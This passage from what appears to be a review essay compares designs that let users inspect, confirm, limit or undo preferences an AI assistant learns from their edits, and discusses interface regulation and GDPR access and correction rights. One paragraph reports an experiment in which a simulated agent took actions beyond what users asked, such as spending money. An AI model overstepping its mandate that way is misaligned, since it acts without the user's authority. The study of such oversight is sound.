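| Confirmation before storing | Five questions a week | The user has to decide before seeing the effects |
| Undo, with a link to the source edit | None until something looks wrong | It depends on the user noticing |

The evidence is weakest for notices at each use, since neither general warnings nor frequent permission requests have made users reliably careful. A list of sources that users can open, like ChatGPT's, avoids most of the interruption but has little effect if nobody opens it.

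Asking users to confirm a memory before it is stored has more support, though most of that support is opinion. After their interviews, Zhang and colleagues proposed a "review and commit" step that would keep each new memory pending until the user approves, edits or rejects it, but they haven't tested it. *Before Bringing It Up* reports that no interviewee argued against being asked before an AI companion used a memory, but cautions that this doesn't mean people want to be asked every time.

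Users can also make such decisions in advance by setting general rules. Xu and colleagues built FENCE, which lets people choose kinds of sensitive information, such as health, that the assistant should never remember. Twelve of the 15 participants found it easier to understand than cleaning up memories afterwards, and ten trusted it more, but it didn't significantly reduce mental effort. People may find it easier to name sensitive topics in advance than to predict which of their edits an assistant will misread.

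*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives a reason for caution about rules set in advance. In its experiment, 113 people supervised an agent's simulated day. Some approved each of the agent's 18 actions separately, while others first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

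Participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting the rules. The share of excessive actions they blocked was also 20 percentage points lower. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. An assistant that asks "Should I always leave out openers?" may well get the same answer, "ask me", leaving the user with more questions and no better protection.

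The digest is the hardest design to assess, because there seem to be no tests of digests for learned preferences. In principle, it suits preferences for leaving something out, because a user who doesn't notice a missing opener won't click "undo" but can still recognise a wrong statement in a list. Its success depends on whether people keep reading it carefully after the first few weeks.

The best argument for undo with a link is that participants in a study by Monteiro and colleagues used the links to judge the conclusions. However, the study lasted only 90 minutes, and participants had been asked to look. The link also helps only if undoing a preference removes every copy, including those that a method like CIPHER stores after unedited drafts.

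Combining these designs can offset their individual weaknesses. A weekly digest could include a line like this: "Leaves polite openers out of all emails. Based on one deletion, in an email to Sam. Used in 41 drafts." Options beside it could let the user keep the preference, limit it to Sam, or undo it. The user could answer the first three audit questions from that line, and a pair of drafts to Priya would help with the fourth. The assistant could ask before storing a preference only when the preference rests on little evidence and could do real harm, such as one that lets it send emails without approval.

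### Interface rules and legal rights

Companies have some incentive to provide these controls because people like them, but could also remove them or hide them in a menu. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes regulating what users see and can do. It examines 22 agent systems and identifies six features that a regulator could require. One is memory that users can easily find, inspect and edit, as in Cursor.

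This kind of rule has precedents. Several countries require marketing emails to include an easy way to unsubscribe, and privacy laws in the EU and California require controls for consent or opting out. Feng and colleagues suggest that regulators could also limit how many clicks it takes to reach the memory controls. That would help with the problem 12 of the 15 participants in Xu and colleagues' study had, though a button that is easy to find can still have little effect.

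Feng and colleagues also want independent evaluators to check that required features work. For memory, an evaluator could plant a preference through a series of edits, delete it with an ordinary user's controls, and compare later drafts with those from an account that never had the preference. This would test the fourth audit question, which a company could otherwise avoid by offering an editable page that has little effect on the output. The 2025 proposal doesn't include such a test or any trial with users.

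Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people some access to what a company has inferred about them, by letting them obtain a copy of the personal data it processes. Dash and colleagues got their 2,050 memories from people who requested their ChatGPT data this way and donated it to research. The files contained the text of each memory, and the researchers could trace each one to the message that triggered it. The files were therefore enough to answer the first two audit questions for saved memories, at least for someone able to search the technical records.

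The GDPR also gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. Correcting a note that wrongly lists a user as vegetarian is fairly simple. It is much less clear what a company would have to correct if a user objected to a preference for short emails that existed only as a direction in the model's hidden states, or as a slight change to weights that millions of people share.
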